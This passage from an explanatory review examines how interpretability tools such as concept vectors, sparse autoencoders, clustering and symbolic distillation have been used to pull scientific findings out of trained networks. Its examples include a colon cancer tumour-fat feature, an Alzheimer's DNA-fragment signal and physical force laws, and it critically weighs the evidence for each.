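1. Collect images that show the concept, such as hairy skin, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v, which points towards "more hair".
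3. For each image of a class, such as melanoma, calculate how fast the class score f rises as the activations move in that direction: S = ∇f(h) · v.
4. Report the share of those images for which S is positive.

In the two-unit network, the gradient is (3, 0) and v is (0, 1), so S is 0 and hair correctly appears irrelevant. But if the hairy examples also had darker moles, the probe would give weight to both units. If v were (0.6, 0.8), S would be 1.8 for every image and the TCAV score would be 100%, even though the network would still ignore hair.

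Even a random direction can get a high score, because TCAV counts only the signs. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times with different random images and compare its scores with those of vectors trained on random images alone. This comparison helps rule out high scores that arise by chance, but not those that arise from the dark moles.

Ablation is a more direct test. It removes the concept from the activations and reruns the rest of the network:

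h′ = h − (h · v) v

With v = (0, 1), this sets h₂ to zero and the output stays the same. With v = (0.6, 0.8), it also removes some of the darkness, so the output changes and hair again looks important. Ablation can also make an important property look unimportant, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the part that researchers remove.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

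Clustering needs no labels. A common version, k-means, places k centres among the activations and assigns each item to the nearest one, choosing the centres to minimise

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the centre of item i's cluster. People then look at the items nearest each centre and try to say what they have in common. Each item belongs to one cluster only, which is awkward if it has several interesting properties.

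A sparse autoencoder allows an item to have several properties at once. It converts the activations into a longer list of features, z, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction, stored as a column of W_d, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

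The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active for any one input.

Suppose h is (2, 2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild h from 2 of the first direction and 2 of the second, with a sparsity penalty of 4λ, or from 2.8 of the third, with a penalty of 2.8λ. Training favors the single feature because its penalty is lower. So when two units often rise together, the autoencoder tends to learn a separate feature for the combination, whether or not the rest of the network uses the combination as a single quantity.

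Researchers still have to check which features affect the prediction. One way is to multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is the gradient-times-input method, applied to features instead of pixels.

### Tumour cells beside fat

Clustering has led to a sign of colon cancer that pathologists can score by eye. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of surgically removed tumours. All the slides came from stage II or III cases at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. They developed the network on 3,652 cases and tested it on 1,239 others from the same years (1984 to 2007) and on 738 from 2008 to 2013.

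The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with a modest AUROC of 0.70 in the first test set and 0.69 in the second. It had learned something beyond the usual risk factors, since nine of them, including tumour grade and how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its predictions.

The researchers then cut the slides into patches about half a millimetre wide and sorted them into 200 clusters. They based the clusters on activations from a different network, which detects whether two images look alike, so the clusters were not necessarily concepts that the survival network had learned. In a regression, the amounts of the clusters in a patient's slides together explained 73% of the variation in the survival network's scores in the first test set and 80% in the second. Ten clusters alone explained about 60%.

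Three pathologists described those ten. One contained out-of-focus patches, and patients with more of these had lower predicted risk in the first test set, though not clearly in the second. The network could have been using blur as a shortcut, but the blurred patches also mostly showed low-grade tumour, which has a better prognosis, so tumour grade may explain the link instead.

The highest-risk cluster showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour-adipose feature. When they ran the survival network on individual patches, those in this cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches where pathologists had marked cancer invading lymph or blood vessels, a well-known sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03.

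These patch scores are better evidence at level 1 than the regression is, because they come directly from the survival network, but they don't show which part of the patch matters. Editing the image to replace the fat with other tissue, while leaving the tumour cells unchanged, would help to show this.

The amount of the feature, measured by computer, also predicted survival by itself, with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test set and 0.68 in the second, nearly as high as the network's. This is a level 2 result, since all the patients came from Graz. The slurred downstroke in the electrocardiogram study fell much further short of its network's performance.

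The feature predicted survival even when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in one depth category, called T3. They checked this because the feature might only show how deep the tumour has grown, which doctors already record. Much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscular wall, so a tumour has to grow through the wall to reach that fat.

### Scoring it under a microscope

A pathologist needs to be able to recognise the feature before anyone can test it without the model. Wulczyn and colleagues showed 200 patches to two pathologists and three non-pathologists. The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% of them correctly, and the non-pathologists between 90.0% and 95.5%. The feature seems easy to learn, although identifying it in a patch is easier than judging a whole tumour.

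L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), tried the harder task on slides from 258 consecutive patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images and practised on archived cases. They then examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and graded the feature as absent, present in one spot, present in several spots or widespread.

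They chose the same grade out of four in 72% of cases and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. Two people who each called 24% of cases widespread at random would agree about 64% of the time, so L'Imperio and colleagues also report κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80).

The table compares death rates between patients with and without the feature, after adjusting for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means that the death rate at any given time was 87% higher in patients with the feature.

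| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46 to 1.78) | 0.62 (0.14 to 2.73) |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.84) | 0.79 (0.23 to 2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The main planned analysis counted the feature as present if it was in several spots or widespread. The hazard ratio was 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) for death from any cause and 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) for death from the cancer. The second ratio was not statistically significant, and it was imprecise because only 36 patients had died of the cancer.

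L'Imperio and colleagues describe the link as depending on quantity, but their table looks more like a threshold effect, with no sign of extra risk until the feature is widespread. The two middle groups are too small to settle which is right. Pilot data from 200 cases had prompted the analysis by amount, and the team doesn't report whether those cases were among the 258. If they were, the "widespread" result is partly based on the same patients whose data prompted the analysis.

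The study moves the feature to level 3 because the patients, hospital, country and pathologists were all new. But ten of the 17 authors, including all six credited with the statistical analysis, had also worked on the Graz study. Google, whose researchers led the first study, paid for part of the second and helped design it, though its staff did not collect the data or have access to all of it.

### The same sign, found without a network

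Better evidence comes from pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, who had found almost the same feature with a microscope. They called it SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas) and published it in 2021, the same year as the tumour-adipose feature. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes the two as "very similar but not identical". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if a tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

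Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, examined 175 published patches of the tumour-adipose feature and found direct contact between tumour and fat in 67% of them. They found it in all 25 patches closest to the cluster's centre and in none of 125 patches from outside the cluster. Some of the feature patches without contact had a thin layer of other tissue between the tumour and the fat. Others had no tumour next to the fat, only inflammation or clumps of nerve cells that resembled it.

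So the cluster may be an imprecise proxy for direct contact between tumour and fat. To test this, Reitsam and colleagues looked for the tumour-adipose feature in 138 tumours without direct contact from a public collection. The 45 patients whose tumours had the feature did slightly worse overall, but the difference in survival was not significant (p = 0.22). A moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group this small. Still, the result gives some reason to think that direct contact matters more than proximity.

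Much more data now supports direct contact than the machine's version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined eight groups of patients from Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. The hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01), based on 5,932 patients. The people who proposed the sign led this analysis, and every study was retrospective. But the results varied little between groups, and the original studies adjusted for other risk factors.

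Other networks seem to respond to the same thing. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, studied a survival network that members of the team had earlier trained on German patients. Tumours with direct contact had 8.4 times the odds of being in its high-risk group, after accounting for depth and spread to the lymph nodes. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that the most influential cluster for a network trained to predict spread to the lymph nodes showed fat and inflammation with occasional tumour cells.

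The association is therefore solidly at level 3, with far more independent support than most of the signs described so far. Its cause is uncertain. Genes for handling fat, including *FABP4* and *CD36*, are more active in tumours with the feature, so the cancer may be feeding on the fat cells. Alternatively, an aggressive tumour might be better at breaking through to them. Blocking *FABP4*'s protein has shrunk tumours in laboratory models of ovarian cancer, and a similar experiment in colon cancer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

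### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In a more recent case, a sparse autoencoder produced the hypothesis, which has been tested much less. Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood, and the company Prima Mente built a model of this DNA called Pleiades. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the company trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens, which represent DNA letters and methyl groups, chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

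In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire investigated how the classifier worked. Probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the activations, so they could not show which one the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to trace the prediction back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

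This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. Fragment length plausibly carries information because DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools that protect it from being cut. Each spool holds 147 letters of DNA, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next, so fragment lengths partly reflect how a cell had packed its DNA and how it died.

To turn this into something people could measure, Goodfire calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements. Goodfire then ran a selection procedure on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90% of them. A logistic regression on those 11 replaced both Pleiades and the classifier.

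Goodfire tested it on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, and built rival models in the same way from the older kinds of measurement.

| Measurements in the model | AUROC in 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

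Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than methylation. The results favour fragment length by 0.23, but they are also compatible with no difference. Judging by the intervals, the standard errors are about 0.10 for fragment length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.13²), or about 0.16, and a 95% interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.55.

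That calculation is a little conservative, since both models scored the same 25 people and their errors may partly cancel. The proper test would resample the people many times and record the gap each time. With about 100 people, a true gap of 0.23 would have an 80% chance of being significant even by the conservative calculation.

A bigger sample would not remove confounding. Goodfire warns that fragment length may be predictive because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with something else, such as how the samples were collected. When a tube of blood sits too long, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If staff processed patients' blood later than healthy volunteers' blood, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without reflecting anything in the brain. Goodfire ranked the regions within each person, which removes a shift that affects all regions equally,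 but some regions may shift more than others.

The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result counts against a general effect of brain disease, but a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were handled would produce the same result, because the quirk would be absent from the Parkinson's data.

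Goodfire said tests on larger groups were under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Prima Mente was also following people over time and collecting blood and brain tissue. Neither company appears to have published results from this work by early December 2026. The claim that the classifier relies on fragment length has reasonable support at level 1, though deleting the nine features and rerunning the classifier would be a more convincing test. The claim about the disease has only slight support at level 3.

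### Would an untrained network give the same features?

Sparse autoencoders, like probes, can give plausible results on networks with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated system that describes features and scores the descriptions often rated the resulting features about as highly as those from trained models.

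As with the probes on random copies of BERT, the features reflect structure already in the text. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only for the word "river", and a person will understand it immediately.

Defenders of autoencoders can argue that trained networks also have more abstract features, which a random network would not produce as easily. This fits Heap and colleagues' recommendation to measure how abstract the features are as well as run the random control. Posner and colleagues describe encouraging work in which autoencoders recovered known binding sites and structural patterns from the protein model ESM-2. The parts of a binding site can lie far apart in a protein's sequence and come together only when the protein folds, so a random network is less likely to produce a feature for binding sites. A copy of the model with random weights would still be the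 right comparison, because some sites also have a recognisable local sequence.

The objection matters for the Alzheimer's study because fragment length is such a simple property that even an untrained copy of Pleiades would probably produce different activations for long and short fragments. Finding features for length is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about biology. The argument depends on the next step, in which Goodfire traced the classifier's predictions to those features, and the objection doesn't directly undermine that step.

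Training the same classifier on an untrained Pleiades would still be worthwhile. If it detected Alzheimer's equally well, the signal would be simple enough that researchers could have found it by measuring fragments directly. The hypothesis could still be true, but the large model would mostly have served to draw attention to it. Goodfire makes a similar, fairly modest claim that interpretability helps researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first.

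### When the model has learned the wrong thing

Even a clear concept that the model uses can be misleading about the world. Posner and colleagues discuss Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Researchers hoped that the connections inside these models would reveal which genes control which others. A systematic study of the models' attention patterns, which show what information the models combine, found that the connections mostly reflected co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells.

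Co-expression is weak evidence that one gene controls another. Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. B and C then rise and fall together, so a model can predict C from B very well and may contain a strong link between them, but silencing B would not change C. In a second study also described by Posner and colleagues, such models did not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

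Posner and colleagues think the problem lies more with the models than with the tools. Training rewards good predictions, and many of these can be made from co-expression alone, so the model may contain no account of gene control to extract. They think researchers should build models that favour reusable mechanisms from the start.

I find the protein results hard to square with a blanket version of this view,

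 since ESM-2 also trained only to predict and still yielded binding sites. The difference may lie in the data. Evolution has tested countless changes to proteins and discarded the ones that failed, whereas a snapshot of gene activity records no such experiments. Co-expression links can also still be useful as a list of candidates, provided that somebody then silences the genes.

### A network with room for only a few concepts

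Work on dark matter shows what building for interpretation can look like. Galaxies sit inside haloes, which are large clumps of dark matter. Cosmologists usually describe how a halo's density ρ falls with distance r from its centre by a formula with two adjustable numbers, ρₛ and rₛ, called the Navarro–Frenk–White profile:

ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

The formula works well out to the virial radius, roughly the halo's edge, and less well beyond it. In *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022) asked how many numbers are needed to describe a halo's profile.

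The network's encoder compresses a three-dimensional map of a simulated halo into a few numbers, called latents. Its decoder receives only the latents and a distance r, and predicts the density at that distance. The decoder gets all its information about a particular halo through the latents, so they have much less room for information the decoder doesn't use.

Training also charges the network for each latent. The encoder gives every latent a mean m and a spread s, and the penalty is

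½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A latent that always has m = 0 and s = 1 adds no penalty and contains no information about the halo. Training therefore favors using a latent only if it improves the predictions, and discourages storing the same information twice.

Two latents were enough to describe the density out to the virial radius, and the standard formula also has two parameters. Beyond that radius the network needed a third. To find out what each latent meant, the researchers calculated its mutual information with the density at each distance. Mutual information is zero if the latent and the density are unrelated, and unlike a correlation it also detects curved relationships. The third latent carried information about the outer region, where matter is still falling in.

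In a follow-up, *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks* (2024), Lucie-Smith and colleagues compared the latents with each halo's history, which the network had never seen. The inner profile was related to the halo's early formation, as cosmologists already knew. A single latent described the outer profile and varied with how fast the halo had recently been gaining mass.

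The link between recent growth and the outer profile was partly known, because Diemer and Kravtsov had reported in 2014 that fast-growing haloes have steeper outer profiles. The network added evidence that one number is enough. This is a level 2 result, since it comes from simulated haloes and mutual information can't show that growth causes the shape. Simulations make a causal test unusually feasible, because cosmologists can adjust the starting conditions so that the same halo gains its mass earlier or later, then check whether the outer profile changes as the third latent predicts.

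## Symbolic distillation: turning a trained network into a formula

The halo network compressed the outer profile into one number, but people still had to work out what that number meant. Symbolic distillation instead aims to produce an explicit equation, usually by symbolic regression (a search for short formulas).

### Searching for a formula

A computer can store a formula as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the ends of the branches and operations where the branches meet. The formula m × x / (r × r) has four ends (m, x, r and r) and three operations, so its tree has seven nodes. Programs usually measure complexity by counting nodes, sometimes with extra weight for operations such as logarithms. The number of possible trees grows very quickly with size. With ten symbols, there are up to ten million strings of length seven.

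PySR, the symbolic regression program mentioned earlier, copes with this by imitating evolution. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise its procedure:

1. Start several separate populations of formulas.
2. Pick a few formulas from one population, usually two, and compare them on accuracy and simplicity.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another good formula.
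4. From time to time, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x), tune their constants and move some of them between populations.

The output is a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Longer formulas nearly always fit better, so choosing by accuracy alone would favour the longest. PySR instead gives each candidate a score by comparing it with the next simpler one on the list:

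score = ln(error of the simpler candidate / error of this candidate) / (increase in complexity)

Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Complexity | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.10 | – |
| 7 | 0.001 | ln(100) / 2 = 2.30 |
| 12 | 0.0009 | ln(1.11) / 5 = 0.02 |

The rule picks the formula of complexity 7 because two extra nodes cut the error a hundredfold, whereas the next five cut it by only a tenth.

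### Why distil one part at a time

Symbolic regression works poorly when there are many inputs. Suppose the true formula has the form f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), and there are a billion candidates for each of f and g. A search for both together has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take about 32,000 years at a microsecond each. Searching for them separately leaves only two billion formulas to consider and would take about half an hour.

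Searching for g separately requires examples of its outputs, which the raw data don't contain. A neural network can supply them if it has one part for g and another for f. Researchers train the whole network on the data, record each part's inputs and outputs, and fit a formula to each part's set.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried symbolic regression without this step. They ran it on raw data from six particles that attract each other, to find a formula for the acceleration of particle 2. The resulting formula fitted the data very poorly. It used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6, but no masses and not even the position of particle 2.

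### A network that passes messages

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as a connection. If vᵢ lists the properties of particle i, such as its position and mass, the network computes

eᵢⱼ = φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Eᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

âᵢ = φᵥ(vᵢ, Eᵢ)

The edge function φₑ produces a "message", a list of up to 100 numbers, for each pair. The network adds up the messages that reach particle i, and the node function φᵥ turns the total into a predicted acceleration âᵢ. Both functions are ordinary neural networks. The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a particle's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it, but the messages need not be forces.

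Training minimises the average error in the accelerations plus a penalty on the messages:

loss = average |aᵢ − âᵢ| + 0.01 × average |eᵢⱼ|

This is the L1 penalty, the same kind that makes a sparse autoencoder's activations sparse. It shrinks any message component that doesn't help the prediction, so in a two-dimensional simulation only about two of the 100 components should remain.

The surviving components should also be linear combinations of the true forces. Suppose we ignore mass and the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, φᵥ must map the message e₁ to the force f₁. With two, it must map e₁ + e₂ to f₁ + f₂. So φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂), which means that φᵥ is linear in the messages. If the messages have as many components as the force, this map can normally be inverted, so each message component is a fixed linear combination of the force components.

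The spring simulation is a good example. The network saw only accelerations, and the formula for its main message component was

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations and r is the distance. This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 exerts a force proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) horizontally and Δy(1 − 1/r) vertically, so the component is a mixture of the two.

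### Choosing from a real list

The rule for choosing a formula worked well on a simulated force that weakens as 1/r. The table shows part of the list of formulas that Cranmer and colleagues published, with scores calculated from the formulas' errors. Here m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force. Because Δx/r gives the direction, a 1/r force appears as Δx/r².

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
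| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | The same, minus 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula of complexity 16 has the highest score, and it has the right form.

On the published errors for a 1/r² force, a formula that leaves out Δx scores 0.44 and beats one that includes both directions, which scores 0.42 even though its error is almost nine times smaller. The more accurate formula scores lower because the improvement came in several steps instead of one. Anyone using the rule should therefore read the whole list of formulas, not only the top-scoring one.

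### Which networks gave up their force laws

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network. The standard version had 100 message components and no penalty. The bottleneck version had only as many components as the simulation had dimensions. The other two had many components, one with the L1 penalty and the other with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty like the one on the halo network's latents.

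Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own software and added a version that prunes the least variable components during training. The R² column shows how closely the 2020 messages matched a mixture of the true forces, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | R² (2020) | Force laws recovered in 2020, out of 8 | Messages with the right form in 2026, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
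| Standard | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 | 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.98 to 1.00, but almost 0 for charges | 6 | 6 |
| KL penalty | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 | 4 |
| Pruning | – | – | 8 |

The 2020 tests covered four force laws (electric charges, springs, 1/r and 1/r²) in two and three dimensions. The 2026 tests covered the same four in two dimensions, with two messages each. The 2026 scoring was fairly generous, since it accepted some formulas with a small stray constant or with only one of the two directions.

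Prediction accuracy did not show which networks had learned forces. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of the four message-passing versions in 2020, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces (R² = 0.002). In the 2026 charge simulations, only the bottleneck and pruned networks yielded the law in both messages, but the standard and L1 networks predicted slightly better.

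The bottleneck works best, but it requires knowing how many components the force has. Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid this requirement. However, they describe pruning until the number of components matches the dimension of the system, so it is unclear when someone studying an unfamiliar system should stop.

### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues moved from simulated particles to the solar system. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

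The researchers didn't tell the network the masses. It had one adjustable number per body, fixed at 1 for the Sun, and learned these numbers along with the edge function. They did build in a good deal of physics:

- Newton's second law, because the network divided the total message by the body's adjustable number to get its acceleration.
- Newton's third law, because the network computed one force for each pair and gave the other body its exact opposite.
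- The assumption that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The network saw only the separations between bodies, and the researchers rotated the whole system at random during training.
- Helpful coordinates, namely the direction and the logarithm of the distance.

PySR then tested over a hundred million formulas on 500 examples from the edge function, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best was Newton's law:

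F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³

Here r⃗ is the separation vector, so the force weakens as 1/r². The fitted value of G was very close to the true one. Over the three test years, the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on any others. This is expected because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the only evidence about its mass is how other bodies move. That evidence is limited for Venus, which has no moons, and for Mars, whose moons were too small to include.

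The third law was probably more important than its place in the list suggests. Without it, a message could represent the acceleration that one body causes in another, and the mass of the receiving body would never appear in the formula. Requiring messages to be equal and opposite rules this out, because the Earth and the Moon exert equal forces on each other but have very different accelerations. The orbit-predicting transformer described earlier had no such constraints, which may be one reason its extracted formulas did not resemble Newton's law.

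The data that Lemos and colleagues describe as observations are computed orbits of 31 bodies, sampled every half hour, from NASA's HORIZONS system. NASA computes these orbits by fitting a gravitational model to measurements, so the data already reflected Newton's law, with small corrections for relativity. The result still shows that the method can find a law and 30 unknown masses together, but under cleaner conditions than researchers would have when looking for an undiscovered law.

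### SymTorch

Tan and colleagues released SymTorch, software for distilling any network written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. The user picks a part of the network, and SymTorch records that part's inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR. SymTorch can then replace the part with the chosen formula and continue training the rest. Miles Cranmer, who co-authored SymTorch, also wrote PySR and worked on both earlier studies, so the three projects are not independent tests of the method.

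Besides the force laws, Tan and colleagues distilled solutions to three differential equations. They used physics-informed neural networks, which are trained both to fit the data and to satisfy a known equation. Each network had only ten data points, but once trained, it could generate thousands more for PySR.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat spreading along a rod | e^(−1.974t) sin(πx) | e^(−1.981t) sin(3.144x) |
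| Wave on a string | sin(πx) cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 e^(−2t) cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) cos(19.625t) |

All three formulas have nearly the right form, but they are solutions to equations the researchers supplied, not new laws. The heat and wave networks each had to find only one physical constant, such as how fast heat spreads, and the distilled formulas gave both constants to within about 1%.

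A test on arithmetic went less well. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string, then fitted formulas to its answers. The correct formula was on PySR's list for every task except counting, but the rule never chose it. For multiplication it chose

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

which is the correct product plus a strange correction. The correction is small for most values of x₀ and very large for a few, so it probably fits a handful of wrong answers. Distillation describes the network, including its mistakes.

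Many medical networks have no part that corresponds to a force or any other single quantity. For these, SymTorch can fit a formula around one case at a time, as LIME does with a linear model. On a diabetes dataset, the formulas matched the network's predictions for five sampled patients better than LIME's linear models did. But each patient got a different formula, with different variables, so none is a candidate for a general mechanism.

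### A wrong choice of variables

Many laws are short only when written in the right variables. The distance r between two particles is a single node in an expression tree, but writing it in terms of their coordinates takes ten nodes, even if squares and square roots count as one operation each. Cranmer and colleagues therefore gave the search Δx, Δy and r. On an unfamiliar problem, nobody knows which combinations of variables to supply.

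The usual sign of this problem is a long formula full of unremarkable constants, with an error that falls gradually along the list without a sharp drop. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) report that searching for a whole law in one step often produces long, physically meaningless formulas that generalise poorly. They instead build the law from smaller pieces with clear physical meanings.

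SymTorch's test on the Lorenz system, a set of three short equations with chaotic behaviour, shows the problem. Tan and colleagues mixed the three variables into ten, then trained a network to compress them back to three and predict how they change. The distilled equations were much longer than the originals, but when converted back to the original variables, they traced the system's two-lobed shape, and they predicted 200 new trajectories better than the network did.

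The choice of variables explains only part of the extra length. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and a linear change of variables can't alter that. The distilled equations contain products of three variables, so those terms must come from errors in the network or the fit.

*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) uses a network's derivatives to look for better variables and simpler pieces. For example, if a function is the sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, then ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. If a trained network passes this test, the method can split the problem into two smaller ones.

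### Formulas that agree only where someone has tested them

Two formulas can be indistinguishable on the available data but differ elsewhere. One of SymTorch's formulas for charges contains 1/((r + 0.036)r²) where the expected form has 1/r³. The distilled force is 3.5% too weak at a distance of 1 and 42% too weak at a distance of 0.05.

Held-out data from the same range won't expose this. A better check is to calculate where the predictions of the best few formulas from the list differ most, because a new measurement would be most useful there. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that its method recovers the true law in the limit of complete measurements, but only under an identifiability condition that in effect excludes rival laws that fit equally well.

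Some differences are harmless. Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to learn energies instead of forces, and the formula for two charges included extra terms that did not depend on position. Those terms don't affect the motion, which depends only on how the energy changes with position.

### Constants that absorb a missing term

A formula can omit part of the true expression and still fit the data closely if errors in its constants compensate. SymTorch's oscillator formula omits the phase shift of −0.10, but its frequency is 19.625 instead of 19.90, which compensates for the missing shift. The formula's oscillation is in step with the true one at about t = 0.36 and 10 degrees apart from it at t = 1, where the data end. By t = 10 they would be about 150 degrees apart, although the real oscillation would have died away by then.

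The sign of this is that a constant changes when researchers refit the formula to a different range of the data. Over a longer period, the fitted frequency would move towards 19.90. A constant that describes something real should stay the same, within its uncertainty, whichever range they use.

### A network that splits the problem differently

A network can predict well and still divide the calculation differently from how a physicist would. In both the 2020 and 2026 experiments, the mass of the receiving particle is missing from the distilled 1/r and 1/r² laws. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can learn accelerations instead of forces, so that the node function only passes on the total. The predictions are the same either way, but a reader who mistook the formula for a force law would conclude that the force on an object doesn't depend on its own mass.

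Comparing the messages with the true forces shows whether the messages are forces or accelerations, but this requires already knowing the law. Swapping the two particles is a more practical test. If the messages are forces, the message from A to B should be equal and opposite to the one from B to A, whereas accelerations will differ in size by the ratio of the masses.

Retraining the network from a different random start also tests the formula. The mixture of directions, such as 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy, will change from run to run, but the dependence on distance should stay the same. If that changes too, the formula reflects how one particular network happened to compute its predictions.

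*From Data to Laws* (2026) argues more broadly that fitting a formula only after training may not be the best approach, because it splits the work into two stages. Training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the parts of the network are easy to describe. The L1 penalty and the bottleneck are used during training to make those parts easier to describe. SymTorch instead lets the rest of the network adjust after a formula has replaced one of its parts. In the Lorenz test, this reduced the formula's error on the original trajectory from 15.7 to 12.7, compared with 8.2 for the unmodified network.

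## Which distilled equations held up on new physical data

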